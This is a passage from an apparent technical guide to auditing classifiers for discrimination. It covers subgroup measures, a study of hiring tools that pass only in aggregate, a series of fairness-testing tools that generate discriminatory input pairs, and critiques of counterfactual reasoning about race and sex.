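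Kearns and colleagues instead turn the search into a learning problem. Their measure multiplies a subgroup's share of the population by the difference between its approval rate and the overall rate:

unfairness(g) = P(g) × |P(Ŷ = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | g)|

To find the worst subgroup for the loan classifier, an auditor can give each approved applicant a value of +0.556 and each refused applicant −0.444, so that the values add up to zero. The auditor then looks for a describable group whose total is as far from zero as possible. Standard learning algorithms can attempt this by predicting the decisions from the protected attributes alone. Kearns and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient method can always succeed, even for simple kinds of group. In practice, they used ordinary regression to search groups defined by 18 protected attributes.

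Weighting by size reduces false alarms from tiny groups, but it can also hide severe discrimination against them. Women over 60 score 0.05 × 0.224, or 0.011, compared with 0.034 for group B. Even if the lender refused all 50 of these women, their score would rise only to 0.022. A lender that cares about small groups should set a separate limit on the unweighted gap.

*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) proves that the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits false alarms even when subgroups overlap, if the sample is large and the outcome is binary, as approval is.

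### Groups too small to judge

Some subgroups are so small that no result could show a statistically significant disparity. Ferrara and colleagues calculate this limit for a 5% significance level. If a classifier refuses half of all applicants, it must refuse at least nine members of a group of ten for the difference to be significant. If it refuses 90% of all applicants, a group in which everyone is refused must have at least 35 members for the difference to be significant.

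For groups with few approvals or refusals, a Bayesian interval can replace the usual confidence interval. The method starts from a neutral assumption about the rates, updates it with the observed counts, and draws many plausible pairs of rates to estimate the range of the gap. Between women over 60 and all other applicants, the gap is roughly 10 to 33 percentage points. A sample of fifty women over 60 is therefore enough to show that a disparity exists, but not to measure its size precisely.

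*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends treating a subgroup without a significant result as unresolved instead of fair. The team can collect more data or merge the group with similar ones, but merging women over 60 with younger women would hide the gap again. If the team suspects harm but can't get enough data, it can examine the decision process, including which features the classifier uses and how the protected attribute might influence them.

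### Hiring tools that pass in aggregate

A study by Bommasani and colleagues, led from Stanford University, shows how much testers can miss in a deployed system if they look only at an overall average. The researchers obtained records from pymetrics, a company whose software screens job applicants by how they play online games. The data cover 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. The company trained each model to distinguish at least 50 of an employer's current staff in a role from people chosen at random from its database. Some positions shared a model. The company recommended applicants who scored above 0.5, and it had tried to remove bias from every model.

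Pymetrics' own researchers had earlier pooled data from all the positions and found no ratio below 0.80. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they pooled the data. They then tested each position separately, because American guidelines assess discrimination job by job. They counted a result as adverse impact when a group's ratio was below 0.80 and the difference was statistically significant. They included only positions where at least 30 applicants had stated their race.

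| | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended, all positions together | 53.3% | 52.5% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Ratio to the white rate | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Positions tested | 883 | 772 | 748 | 877 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 8.5% | 17.6% | 6.1% | 1.9% |
| The same, corrected for multiple tests | 5.3% | 10.6% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

Even after correction, 26% of Black applicants' applications and 15% of Asian applicants' applications went to positions with adverse impact. If both groups had been recommended for these positions at the rate of the most favoured group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have advanced.

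Adverse impact also varied by role. After correction, it affected Black applicants in 16.7% of computing and mathematical positions, compared with 3.1% of sales positions. Combining positions into broad occupations hid nearly all of the adverse impact. Only architecture and engineering had ratios below 0.80, at 0.65 for Black and 0.79 for Asian applicants, and those figures come from ten or fewer positions.

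Dunham (2026) reports in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* that Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, compared the pattern to a model that favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs, so that the average looks balanced. Few positions disadvantaged white applicants, however, so averaging seems mainly to have diluted large gaps with small ones rather than cancelled opposite ones. An example in the official guidance for New York City's audit law appears to merge data across positions and employers in the same way, so a tool could have a good published ratio and still disadvantage a group in many jobs.

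The true number of affected positions may be higher, since missing data on race excluded many positions from the test. But comparing each group with whichever group did best in a position makes chance gaps look larger, and the correction for multiple tests doesn't remove that effect. The data come from one company and an unusual kind of screening. They don't show whom the employers hired, how well the applicants would have done the work, or whether a less discriminatory model would have served the employers equally well.

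## Generating pairs of test inputs that reveal discrimination

Flipping the protected attribute in the lender's 1,000 applications exposes 30 discriminatory pairs, but only among people who have already applied. Testers also invent applications and flip the attribute in those to find out how the classifier would treat anyone else, although it is hard to choose which applications to invent.

### Why real records are not enough

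Real records seldom contain two people who differ only in a protected attribute, because people who differ in one respect usually differ in others. The lender could form 240,000 pairs of one applicant from group A and one from group B. Suppose its form has ten ordinary features, and any two applicants have a one-in-five chance of matching on each, independently of the others. Only about one pair in ten million would match on all ten, so the lender would probably have none. Agarwal, Lohia and colleagues (2018) point out in *Automated Test Generation to Detect Individual Discrimination in AI Models* that a model can still treat two such people differently, even if the training data contain no example of such treatment.

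Trying every possible input is often impractical. *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (Du and Chen, 2025) uses eight datasets, for which the number of possible inputs ranges from 9.2 million to about 4 × 10¹⁵. The last column below shows how long it would take to test every input for four of these datasets at a million decisions per second.

| Dataset | Records | Possible inputs | Time to try them all |
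|---|---|---|---|
| Law School | 20,708 | 9.2 million | 9 seconds |
| Adult | 45,222 | 4.8 billion | 80 minutes |
| Credit | 30,000 | 2.0 trillion | 23 days |
| KDD | 284,556 | 4.1 quadrillion | 131 years |

A team with a fast model and few features could therefore test every possible input. But a tester who submits applications through a lender's website might get ten decisions a second, and at that rate would need more than ten days even for the Law School dataset. Solvers can cover some large input spaces without running each input, but most tools run only a selection of inputs.

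### Random sampling with Themis

Themis, the tool by Galhotra and colleagues, selects inputs at random. The tester supplies a list of the features with their permitted values, a confidence level and a margin of error. Themis then estimates the share of all possible inputs for which changing the protected attribute changes the decision:

1. Draw a random value for every feature.
2. Run the software on this input and on copies with other values of the protected attribute. If any copy gets a different decision, count the input as discriminatory.
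3. After a minimum number of inputs, calculate the margin of error, z × √(p(1 − p)/r). Here r is the number of inputs so far, p is the share that were discriminatory, and z depends on the confidence level (1.96 for 95%).
4. Stop if the margin is below the target or the number of inputs has reached a fixed maximum. Otherwise, return to step 1.

If 3% of inputs are discriminatory, Themis needs about 1,120 inputs to estimate that share with a margin of one percentage point at 95% confidence. But when discrimination is rare, its stopping rule can end the test too early. If Themis has found no discriminatory inputs when it reaches the minimum sample size, the estimated share and the calculated margin are both zero, so it stops. With a minimum of 100 inputs and a true share of 3%, it would report 0% about one time in twenty.

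Themis can also search for every set of attributes that, when changed, reverses more than a threshold share of decisions. With 13 attributes there are 8,191 possible sets, so it prunes the search. Suppose that changing sex alone reverses 20% of decisions. Allowing race to change as well can't lower that figure, because every input that already counted still counts. If 20% is above the threshold, Themis can skip testing every larger set that includes sex.

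Galhotra and colleagues found that pruning with a threshold of 75% reduced the number of tests for flip invariance by an average factor of 148, but a few very large savings dominate that average. The geometric mean, which gives them less weight, was 26, and for some systems pruning saved less than a fifth of the tests. Pruning works best on software that discriminates heavily, because small sets of attributes then exceed the threshold early.

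One tested system was a decision tree trained to avoid gender discrimination. Its rates of favourable predictions for men and women differed by only 0.5 percentage points, but changing people's gender in the inputs reversed 11% of its predictions.

### Searching in two phases

Random sampling gives an unbiased estimate but finds examples slowly if discriminatory inputs are rare. In *Automated Directed Fairness Testing*, Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay (2018) proposed searching near the examples already found. Their tool, Aequitas, relies on the assumption that discriminatory inputs cluster together.

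The assumption is reasonable if small changes to an application cause only small changes in its score. Suppose the lender approves scores of 0.60 or more, and an application scores 0.62 when it lists the applicant in group A but 0.59 when it lists the same applicant in group B. Lowering the applicant's income slightly might reduce both scores by 0.01, to 0.61 and 0.58. These are still on opposite sides of the threshold, so the altered application forms another discriminatory pair.

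Most later tools use the same two-phase search. The global phase looks for first examples in different parts of the input space, and the local phase explores around each one:

```
GLOBAL PHASE
choose a set of starting inputs
for each starting input x:
    repeat up to a fixed limit:
        if flipping the protected attribute of x changes the decision:
            save x as a seed and go to the next starting input
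        change some ordinary features of x

LOCAL PHASE
for each seed x:
    repeat up to a fixed limit:
        make a small change to an ordinary feature of x
        if flipping the protected attribute of x changes the decision:
            save x as a result
```

The tools differ in how they choose the starting inputs and which features they change. In its global phase, Aequitas draws random inputs and keeps the discriminatory ones. In its local phase, it repeatedly picks a feature and raises or lowers it by one unit. The simplest version picks both the feature and the direction at random. The semi-directed version learns, for each feature, which direction tends to produce discriminatory inputs, and the fully directed version also learns which features to change.

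Udeshi and colleagues tested Aequitas on six classifiers that predict income from the Adult data, with gender as the protected attribute. For five of the classifiers, the table shows the percentage of generated inputs that were discriminatory. A support vector machine (SVM) separates two categories with a boundary. The "fair" SVM came from earlier research on avoiding discrimination.

| Classifier | Random sampling | Random local search | Fully directed search |
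|---|---|---|---|
| Fair SVM | 3.5% | 39.4% | 70.3% |
| Random forest | 8.3% | 18.3% | 35.0% |
| Decision tree | 0.5% | 2.3% | 6.7% |
| Neural network | 0.3% | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| Ordinary SVM | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1.2% |

The random local search is the best evidence that discriminatory inputs cluster, because its only advantage over random sampling is that it starts from known examples. It raised the success rate by a factor of two to eleven. The fully directed search found 10,000 discriminatory inputs for the neural network in 208 seconds, while random sampling took 6,157 seconds.

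### Decision trees and symbolic execution

Agarwal and colleagues adapted symbolic execution, an established way of testing ordinary programs. It records the conditions a program checks before producing an output, reverses one of them, and uses a solver to find an input that meets the revised conditions. If a program refused a loan because income was below 30,000 and savings were below 5,000, the next test might keep the low income but raise the savings.

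A neural network has no such readable list of conditions, so the researchers' tool, SG, uses an explanation method called LIME to build a small decision tree that approximates the model near a given input. SG then reverses high-confidence conditions in that tree to reach new regions, and low-confidence ones, which are less likely to affect the decision, to stay near a known discriminatory input.

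In 12 tests on logistic regression models, an average of 30.3% of SG's inputs were discriminatory, compared with 6.4% for Themis. For sex in the Adult data, SG found 462 discriminatory inputs and Themis found one, each from about 1,000 attempts. But on a fraud dataset, Themis found three and SG found none. Nearly all of the discriminatory inputs SG found came from its local phase, so it depended on finding a first one.

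### Following the gradient

Themis, Aequitas and SG are black-box tools, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. White-box tools also use the model's internal workings. *White-box fairness testing through adversarial sampling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) introduced ADF, a white-box tool for neural networks. ADF uses the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each feature changed slightly.

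A simple formula shows how one step works. Suppose the loan score is:

score = 0.05 × income band + 0.01 × savings band + 0.04 × g

Here g is 1 for group A and 0 for group B, and the lender approves scores of 0.60 or more. An applicant in income band 9 and savings band 9 scores 0.58 in group A and 0.54 in group B. The classifier rejects both versions, so they are not a discriminatory pair.

The gradient is 0.05 for income and 0.01 for savings, so income has the larger effect. Because the income gradient is positive, a higher income raises the score, and the global phase therefore moves the applicant to income band 10. The classifier now approves the applicant in group A, with a score of 0.63, but refuses the same applicant in group B, with a score of 0.59.

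In the local phase, ADF instead changes the features with the smallest gradients, so that the decisions are likely to stay the same. Lowering the savings band to 8, 7 and 6 gives three more discriminatory pairs. At 5, the group A score falls to 0.59 and the classifier refuses both versions.

To calculate the gradient in a neural network, a computer multiplies the weights along each route from a feature to the output and adds the results. *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two routes, where the gradient is 0.5 × 0.5 + 1.0 × 0.2 = 0.45. This example is linear, like the loan formula, but in most networks the gradient varies between inputs, so ADF has to recalculate it as the search moves.

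In the 2020 experiments, ADF explored nine times as much of the input space as earlier methods and found 25 times as many discriminatory inputs, in one-seventh to one-half of the time. The 2021 version also handles text, by replacing ordinary words with words of similar meaning. It found 2.68 times as many discriminatory text inputs as random changes did.

*Efficient White-Box Fairness Testing through Gradient Search* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhang, 2021) presents EIDIG, a tool that reduces the time spent calculating gradients. In the global phase, EIDIG combines the current gradient with information from earlier steps, a technique called momentum, so that it needs fewer steps. In the local phase, it reuses gradients instead of recalculating them at every step. It found 19% more discriminatory inputs than the best earlier method, with a speedup of 121%.

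*NeuronFair* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2021) identifies biased neurons, those whose activity differs most when the protected attribute changes, and uses them to guide the search for pairs of inputs that reveal discrimination. These neurons also give developers some idea of where in the network the discrimination arises.

ExpGA, the tool in *Explanation-Guided Fairness Testing through Genetic Algorithm* (2022), does not use gradients. It chooses promising seeds using explanation methods, which estimate how much each feature contributed to a decision. A genetic algorithm then starts from these seeds and searches for inputs that reveal discrimination. It repeatedly keeps the inputs that score best on some measure, mixes their features, and changes a few at random.

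### Measuring discrimination in bits

All these tools classify an input as either discriminatory or not. DICE, presented in *Information-Theoretic Testing and Debugging of Fairness Defects in Deep Neural Networks* (Monjezi, Tan and colleagues, 2023), instead measures, in bits, how much information about a person's protected attributes affects the output. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

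In their example, there are two sexes, two races and four age groups, which gives 16 versions of each person. DICE runs the network on all 16 and groups together the versions with nearly equal outputs. If there are N versions and a group contains n of them, the Shannon measure is the sum over all groups of:

(n/N) × log₂(N/n)

The other measure, based on min-entropy, is the base-2 logarithm of the number of groups.

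| Outputs for the 16 versions | Shannon measure | Min-entropy measure |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Four groups of 4 | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Groups of 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1 | 1.875 bits | 2.3 bits |
| All different | 4 bits | 4 bits |

The two measures differ on which of the middle cases is worse. Monjezi and colleagues suggest that developers may want to follow min-entropy, because the uneven case involves a more complex use of the protected attributes. Neither measure reflects how far apart the groups' outputs are. When the protected attribute has only two values, as in the loan example, every discriminatory pair gets exactly one bit, so DICE could not rank the pairs.

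Measuring discrimination in bits also helps the search, because the number of bits can rise gradually, whereas a yes-or-no result shows no progress until the tool finds a discriminatory input. In 15 minutes on the Adult data, with sex as the protected attribute, DICE found 79,000 discriminatory inputs, compared with 21,600 for NeuronFair, 18,200 for ADF and 10,400 for Aequitas. DICE took a few seconds longer to find its first one because it starts recording them only in the local phase.

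### Choosing better starting inputs

In *Enhanced Fairness Testing via Generating Effective Initial Individual Discriminatory Instances*, Ma, Tian and colleagues (2022) improve how seeds are chosen for the search. They train a second model on the same data with everyone's protected attribute changed, and call it "chiral" because it resembles a mirror image of the first. If the two models disagree about a person, the original may be using the protected attribute, so the researchers flip that attribute in the person's record and check whether the original model's decision changes. They then group the confirmed cases by which features influenced the decision and take seeds from each group to get variety.

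Of 1,000 starting inputs chosen this way, an average of 41.5% were already discriminatory, compared with 11.2% when the researchers sampled from clusters of similar records and 4.1% when they sampled at random. The average number of discriminatory inputs that each tool went on to find rose as follows:

| Tool | Its own starting inputs | Starting inputs from Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Aequitas | 123 | 3,225 |
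| SG | 371 | 415 |
| ADF | 3,621 | 4,228 |
| EIDIG | 3,097 | 4,285 |

With better starting inputs, Aequitas came close to ADF's original result without using gradients, so much of ADF's advantage in this comparison came from its starting inputs. The method works without access to the model's internals, but it needs the training data and training settings, which an outside tester would rarely have.

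### Causally perturbed fairness testing

Du and Chen's 2025 tool, CausalFT, works on top of existing generators. They noticed that a protected attribute often affects predictions jointly with one particular non-protected feature. In the Adult data, for example, a network's prediction depends on the combination of age and marital status, while the effect of education is largely separate from age. Earlier tools change marital status and education in the same way.

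CausalFT has four steps:

1. Use the training data to estimate a causal graph, a diagram of which features influence which others. The default method, LiNGAM, assumes that the effects are linear.
2. Among the features that the protected attribute influences directly, choose the one with the largest estimated effect. For race in the Law School data, this is the score on the law school admission test.
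3. Run an existing generator, but allow the two members of a starting pair to differ in both the protected attribute and the chosen feature. Keep those two fixed while changing the other features.
4. If a resulting pair differs in both, look for a new partner that differs only in the protected attribute. If there is none, discard the pair.

Du and Chen added CausalFT to six generators and tested them on eight datasets, each with two or three protected attributes. They used four models (logistic regression, a random forest and two neural networks), and each generator produced 10,000 different inputs. The next table shows the share of these inputs that were discriminatory for gender in the Adult data, on one of the neural networks.

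| Generator | Access | Without CausalFT | With CausalFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuronFair | White-box | 32.5% | 36.1% |
| EIDIG | White-box | 30.8% | 30.1% |
| ADF | White-box | 27.2% | 28.4% |
| ExpGA | Black-box | 26.7% | 24.9% |
| BREAM | Black-box | 25.0% | 26.6% |
| SG | Black-box | 22.6% | 24.8% |

CausalFT improved the generator's result in 93% of the 1,296 comparisons. It did better than choosing the second feature by correlation in 64% of comparisons, and about equally well in another 34%. It added at most about 270 seconds of running time.

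The gains were frequent but, judging by the table, often small. Two thirds of the comparisons concern gaps between groups of generated inputs, either in the overall rate of favourable outcomes or in true positive rates, and larger gaps counted as better testing. These gaps are weaker evidence than discriminatory pairs, because the generated inputs don't represent any real population and nobody knows whether an invented applicant would have repaid a loan.

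Du and Chen state that each final pair must include a real record from the test data, which is hard to reconcile with the results. Such a pair is a record and its flipped copy, so a tester could find it without a search. German Credit has only about 300 test records, but the reported share for gender with NeuronFair implies about 3,300 discriminatory inputs, so most of them can't have met this condition.

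### More seeds and a simpler local search

Quan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Global Search*, asked how a tool should divide its effort between the two phases. They gave ADF, EIDIG and NeuronFair 100,000 local steps each. ADF found 17,694 discriminatory inputs when it took 1,000 steps from each of 100 seeds, and 27,525 when it took 200 steps from each of 500 seeds. The other two tools improved by a similar proportion.

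Their own tool, GRFT, therefore uses its more sophisticated search in the global phase. In that phase, a genetic algorithm looks for inputs whose scores change most when the protected attribute changes. The local phase only raises or lowers a random feature by one unit, and returns to the previous input if the new one is not discriminatory. GRFT needs the model's scores but not its internals.

The measure that guides the genetic algorithm is only approximate, because a large difference in scores may not change the decision. The idea is that when the difference is large, a few more changes to the input will probably change the decision.

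Quan and colleagues tested GRFT and other tools on 261 neural networks, including 64 repaired with earlier researchers' methods and 192 compressed to run on small devices. GRFT found more discriminatory inputs than any of the other tools, and found them faster. On networks repaired by a method called Faire, it found about three times as many as EIDIG, the next best tool, and took an average of 84 seconds, less than 1% of EIDIG's time.

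### What different kinds of access allow

The amount of access determines which tools a tester can use:

- **Decisions only.** Themis and Aequitas need nothing more than a yes or no for each input. They can therefore test a whole lending process, including any rules outside the model.
- **Scores.** GRFT also needs the probability behind each decision, so that it can tell whether a change brings the two versions of an applicant further apart.
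- **Internals.** ADF, EIDIG, NeuronFair and DICE need the network's weights or the activity of its neurons. The developer has these, but an applicant or an outside auditor usually does not.

A tester with access to scores can also estimate gradients without knowing the model's formula. *MAFT* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach, called zero-order gradient search. In the loan example, moving the group B applicant from income band 9 to 10 raises the score from 0.54 to 0.59, so the estimated gradient for income is 0.05 per band. Each estimate needs at least one extra run of the model per feature, whereas a white-box tool can calculate the whole gradient at once.

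Wang and colleagues wrote that earlier black-box methods performed far worse than white-box ones. Du and Chen's results show a smaller difference. In the example above, without CausalFT, the white-box tools had success rates of 27% to 33% and the black-box tools 23% to 27%. On logistic regression, the rates were 17.5% to 18.5% for the white-box tools and 15% to 18% for the black-box tools. GRFT, using only black-box access, later outperformed the white-box tools.

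White-box tools also work on fewer systems. Gradients exist only for models whose output changes smoothly with their inputs, so Du and Chen had to adapt the tools before using them on random forests. And if the lender applies a rule outside the model, such as automatically refusing everyone who has moved house in the past year, the model's gradients will not reflect it.

Black-box testing is also limited in practice by the number of inputs the system will accept. A tester can easily run 100,000 local steps on a copy of the model, but a lender's website would probably block the tester long before that.

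### What a count of discriminatory inputs measures

Researchers usually rank these tools by how many discriminatory inputs they find in a given time or number of attempts. This ranking measures how well a tool searches, not how unfair the classifier is. For the fair SVM, 70% of the inputs from Aequitas's fully directed search were discriminatory, but Udeshi and colleagues estimated by random sampling that only 3.9% of all possible inputs were. If a requirement limits the share of decisions that flipping a protected attribute may change, the team has to estimate that share from a representative sample, because a search can only supply examples.

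A low count can be just as misleading, because it can make a repair look more effective than it is. GRFT found hundreds of thousands of discriminatory inputs in networks repaired by Faire, whereas NeuronFair took 3,324 seconds to find 148 in networks repaired by the same method.

Counts from different studies are not comparable either. For gender in the Adult data, ADF found 781 discriminatory inputs in the study by Ma and colleagues and 18,200 in the one by Monjezi and colleagues. The first study limited each tool to about 10,000 inputs, while the second let each tool run for 15 minutes. A count per minute also depends on the speed of the computer and the model.

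Even within a study, a high count may reflect a single fault. All four discriminatory pairs in the worked example result from the 0.04 that the formula adds for group A, so removing that term would eliminate them. Local search is designed to produce such near-copies. Agarwal and colleagues found that the published code for Themis also counted exact duplicates, and they corrected this before comparing it with SG.

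A count of discriminatory pairs gives equal weight to trivial and serious cases, so a pair scored 0.60 and 0.59 adds as much as a pair scored 0.95 and 0.10. DICE at least ranks its test cases. In an hour on the Adult data it generated 230,593 of them, of which six reached the maximum of 5.3 bits, and a developer could start with those six. The count also doesn't reflect whether anyone resembling the invented applicant exists, which affects how much a pair matters in practice.

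The number of separate faults would be more useful to a developer than the number of inputs that trigger them. Counting the faults requires explaining why the model treats the two inputs in each pair differently. Newer work such as *Fairness Invariants* (2026) studies how to explain fairness bugs.

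## When a failed test shows real discrimination

A discriminatory pair is evidence of a fairness bug only if four things are true:

1. Both inputs describe people who could exist.
2. The two people differ only in ways that the requirement says should not matter.
3. The protected attribute caused the difference between the decisions.
4. People like them will apply.

The cause is usually the easiest condition to establish. If a program gives different decisions on two inputs that differ in a single field, that field caused the difference, unless the program decides partly at random or changed between the two runs. A tester can rule out both exceptions by running each input several times. The other three conditions depend on facts about people, which a tester can't get from the program.

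### Impossible people

The Adult data include a field for family relationship, with values such as "husband" and "wife". Changing only the sex in a married man's record produces a female husband, and the data contain almost no such records. A network trained on the data has had almost no similar examples to learn from, so its decision on the changed record may be arbitrary.

In *FairLay-ML*, Yu, Carreon and colleagues (2024) describe a Black male cleaner who works 80 hours a week and is recorded as a husband. The classifier predicted that he earns more than $50,000. When they changed only his sex to "female", it predicted that he earns less, which looks like discrimination. But when they also changed "husband" to "wife", the prediction went back to more than $50,000.

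Search tools create other impossible people by changing ordinary features too far. The standard example is a ten-year-old loan applicant. Setting a minimum age excludes that applicant, but limiting the range of each feature doesn't exclude the female husband, because "female" and "husband" are both permitted values.

Impossible pairs are sometimes useful. If a formula adds 0.04 to the score of everyone in group A, a pair of ten-year-olds exposes a rule that affects adults too. A neural network may treat adults differently from ten-year-olds, so the tester needs to look for a similar pair among realistic applicants.

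### A hand check of 100 cases

Yu and colleagues measured how often attribute flips give the wrong verdict. They took 100 generated test cases at random from the Adult data, with sex as the protected attribute, and changed by hand any other features that they thought should change with it. They then treated the result for the adjusted pair as the truth. By that standard, the simple flip raised a false alarm in 20.4% of the fair cases and missed 27.5% of the unfair ones. These percentages fit the following counts:

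| | Unfair after adjustment | Fair after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Flip changed the decision | 37 | 10 |
| Flip did not change the decision | 14 | 39 |

So about one in five of the failures was a false alarm, and about one in four of the passes hid a problem.

These rates apply only to one classifier and one set of generated cases. The loan classifier, for example, can't raise false alarms in 20% of fair cases, because a flip changes only 3% of its decisions. The rates also depend on the researchers' opinion of what a comparable woman or man would look like, since that opinion determined which cases counted as fair.

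Other people might have made different adjustments. Yu and colleagues asked 17 students to start from a man with a favourable result, change his sex, and alter up to seven features until the result became unfavourable. Nine succeeded. In all 12 reviews of the altered records, classmates accepted them as possible people, but in six they said the records were no longer close enough to the original, for instance because the education level had changed. Some students also thought a person who had separated could still be a husband or wife. People seem to agree more easily on whether a person could exist than on whether two people are similar.

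### Searching among realistic records

Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Imitator*, tried to avoid unrealistic inputs from the start. Their tool, LIMI, relies on a generative adversarial network, which is a pair of neural networks trained against each other. One network, the generator, turns a list of random numbers into an invented record, and the other tries to tell invented records from real ones. After training, the generator produces fairly realistic records. LIMI searches the space of possible lists, called the latent space, instead of changing age or income directly:

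1. Generate a million records and run the classifier on them.
2. Keep the records on which the classifier is fairly confident, and fit a flat boundary in the latent space between the favourable and unfavourable ones.
3. Move each list z straight to the boundary, using z₀ = z − (w·z + b)w. Here w is a direction of length 1 at right angles to the boundary, and b fixes the boundary's position.
4. Take two more points, 0.3 to either side of z₀, because the flat boundary only approximates the real one.
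5. Turn the three points into records and flip the protected attribute in each, stopping at the first whose decision changes.

Near the decision boundary, the classifier's scores for competing outcomes are almost equal, so changing a protected attribute is more likely to change the result. LIMI needs the classifier's scores and data similar to the training data to build its generator, but it doesn't need access to the classifier's internals.

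To measure realism, Xiao and colleagues compared the generated records with the original dataset on the distribution of each feature's values and the relationships between pairs of features. On neural networks, LIMI scored 80% to 83%, while six earlier tools scored between 41% and 74%. LIMI also found more discriminatory inputs. For gender in the Adult data, it found 86,065 within an hour, while the next best tool, ExpGA, found 40,877.

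The score describes a whole set of records, however, and a set can resemble the data overall while including some impossible people. More seriously, the score covers only one member of each pair. LIMI makes the other member with an ordinary attribute flip, so a realistic husband still becomes a female husband. Xiao and colleagues defend this by reporting that protected attributes were not significantly correlated with other features, and that the average correlation in the Adult data was 0.09. But an average over many features can hide one very strong link, such as the one between sex and "husband".

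Their results do show that realism affects how much discrimination a tester finds. In the Adult data, random inputs understated it. Flipping race changed the decision on 7.1% of random inputs but on 16.3% of real records. For age, the figures were 10.7% and 26.9%. Realistic inputs were also more useful for repair. Retraining on LIMI's results reduced the 16.3% to 8.6%, while retraining on NeuronFair's reduced it only to 13.1%.

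### Relaxed pairs

Tao, Sun and colleagues (2022) report in *RULER* that more than 40% of the inputs that ADF and EIDIG generated were not real discriminatory instances. They trained several models without the protected attributes and had them vote on the right outcome for each generated input. They rejected an input if the vote differed from the recorded outcome of the person from whom the search had started. The figure therefore measures how often those two outcomes differed, not the false alarm rate.

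A search may legitimately change an applicant's correct outcome. Suppose it starts from an applicant who could not repay a loan and raises their income until they could. The vote would then differ from the original record, but the classifier still treats the two groups differently if it approves this richer applicant in group A and refuses them in group B.

The 40% does show that the original outcome is often the wrong label for retraining. In the Adult data, flipping gender changed the decision on 3.6% of random inputs before retraining. Retraining on ADF's inputs reduced this to 1.2% with the voted labels but raised it to 12.1% with the original labels.

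RULER, the repair method of Tao and colleagues, generates records that are closer to real people. It starts from a training record, lets the protected attributes take any permitted value, and lets every other feature change by at most one unit, so the two records can differ in more than the protected attributes. If the decision changes, RULER adds the new record to the training data with the original label.

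The limit of one unit keeps the search close to the original person, but the result can still be unrealistic because a protected attribute can change by any amount. If age is protected, for example, the search can turn a 50-year-old with a doctorate into an 18-year-old with one.

Relaxed pairs also make the cause uncertain. In the loan formula from the previous section, an applicant from group B in income band 10 and savings band 9 scores 0.59, just below the threshold of 0.60. A relaxed partner might belong to group A and be in income band 11. The lender would approve the partner, but it would also approve someone from group B in income band 11, who scores 0.64. The higher income is enough to explain the difference, so this pair is not evidence of discrimination by group.

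This matters less for repair, where the aim is to make the classifier treat similar people alike. Across seven combinations of dataset and attribute, RULER reduced the average share of decisions that a flip changed from 10.8% to 0.2%, compared with 1.7% for EIDIG, the best of three other methods. Accuracy fell by about half a percentage point. But Tao and colleagues measured these shares with strict flips on random inputs, so the figures include impossible applicants.

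### A program that never reads ethnicity

Attribute flips can also miss discrimination altogether. Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues (2017), in *FairSquare*, give the example of a short hiring program:

```
if college_rank <= 5:
    hire
else if years_of_experience - college_rank > -5:
    hire
else:
    reject
```

A lower rank means a better college. The program doesn't read the applicant's ethnicity, so a flip can never change its decision.

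The example also models the applicants. College ranks average 25 with a standard deviation of 10, and experience averages 10 years with a standard deviation of 5. Members of a minority attend colleges ranked five places lower on average, so the model adds 5 to their rank. Under these assumptions, the program hires about 19% of the majority and 9% of the minority, a selection-rate ratio of 0.48. FairSquare, a verification tool, proved that the ratio is below the required 0.90.

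To find the individuals affected, a tester has to change college rank along with ethnicity. An applicant from the majority with 13 years of experience and a college ranked 16th has a difference (experience minus rank) of −3 and gets the job. If the same applicant were from the minority, they would have attended a college ranked 21st and would be rejected with a difference of −8. *Fairness Invariants* generated 30,000 applicants and adjusted them in this way, and the decision changed for 2,250 of them, or 7.5%. Its tool, Remi, also derives rules that describe such failures.

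Whether these 2,250 cases are bugs depends on the requirement. They violate counterfactual fairness, which requires that a person would have received the same decision had they belonged to another group. But an employer who can show that college rank predicts performance might argue that it justifies the difference. Path-specific methods allow for such arguments. An essay in Phenomenal World (2019) describes how these methods change race in a causal diagram, follow its effects along each path to the decision, and keep only the effects on paths that someone has judged fair.

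The number of failures also depends on the model of the population. The five places are given in this example, but a real employer would have to estimate how ethnicity affects college rank.

Albarghouthi and colleagues repaired the program by multiplying experience by five before subtracting college rank. FairSquare then proved that the ratio of minority to majority hiring rates was above 0.90. Under the same assumptions about applicants, the repaired program hires about 87% of the majority and 82% of the minority. It passes largely because it hires nearly everyone, which few employers could do.

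### Whether race or sex can change alone

Adjusting the related features assumes that someone can separate a person's race or sex from its effects. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, rejects the usual method of detecting discrimination, which is to ask what would happen if only a person's race changed. That method has support in American law. As Phenomenal World notes, the computer scientist Judea Pearl cites a decision in which the court asked whether an employer would have acted the same if the employee had been of a different race "and everything else had been the same".

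Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, develop the objection through an analogy with religion. Believing in the authority of the pope is part of what being Catholic means, not an effect of it, much as hydrogen is part of water. Holding such beliefs and practices fixed therefore cannot isolate the effect of Catholicism.

They think the same is true of sex. In the 1970s, the University of California, Berkeley admitted 44% of men and 35% of women who applied to its graduate programmes. Within departments the gap disappeared, because women applied more often to the departments that were hardest to get into. Causal researchers treat choice of department as an effect of sex and hold it fixed to find the direct effect of sex on admission. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that the association of mathematics with men is part of the social meaning of sex,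 so holding department choice fixed describes a world in which sex means something else.

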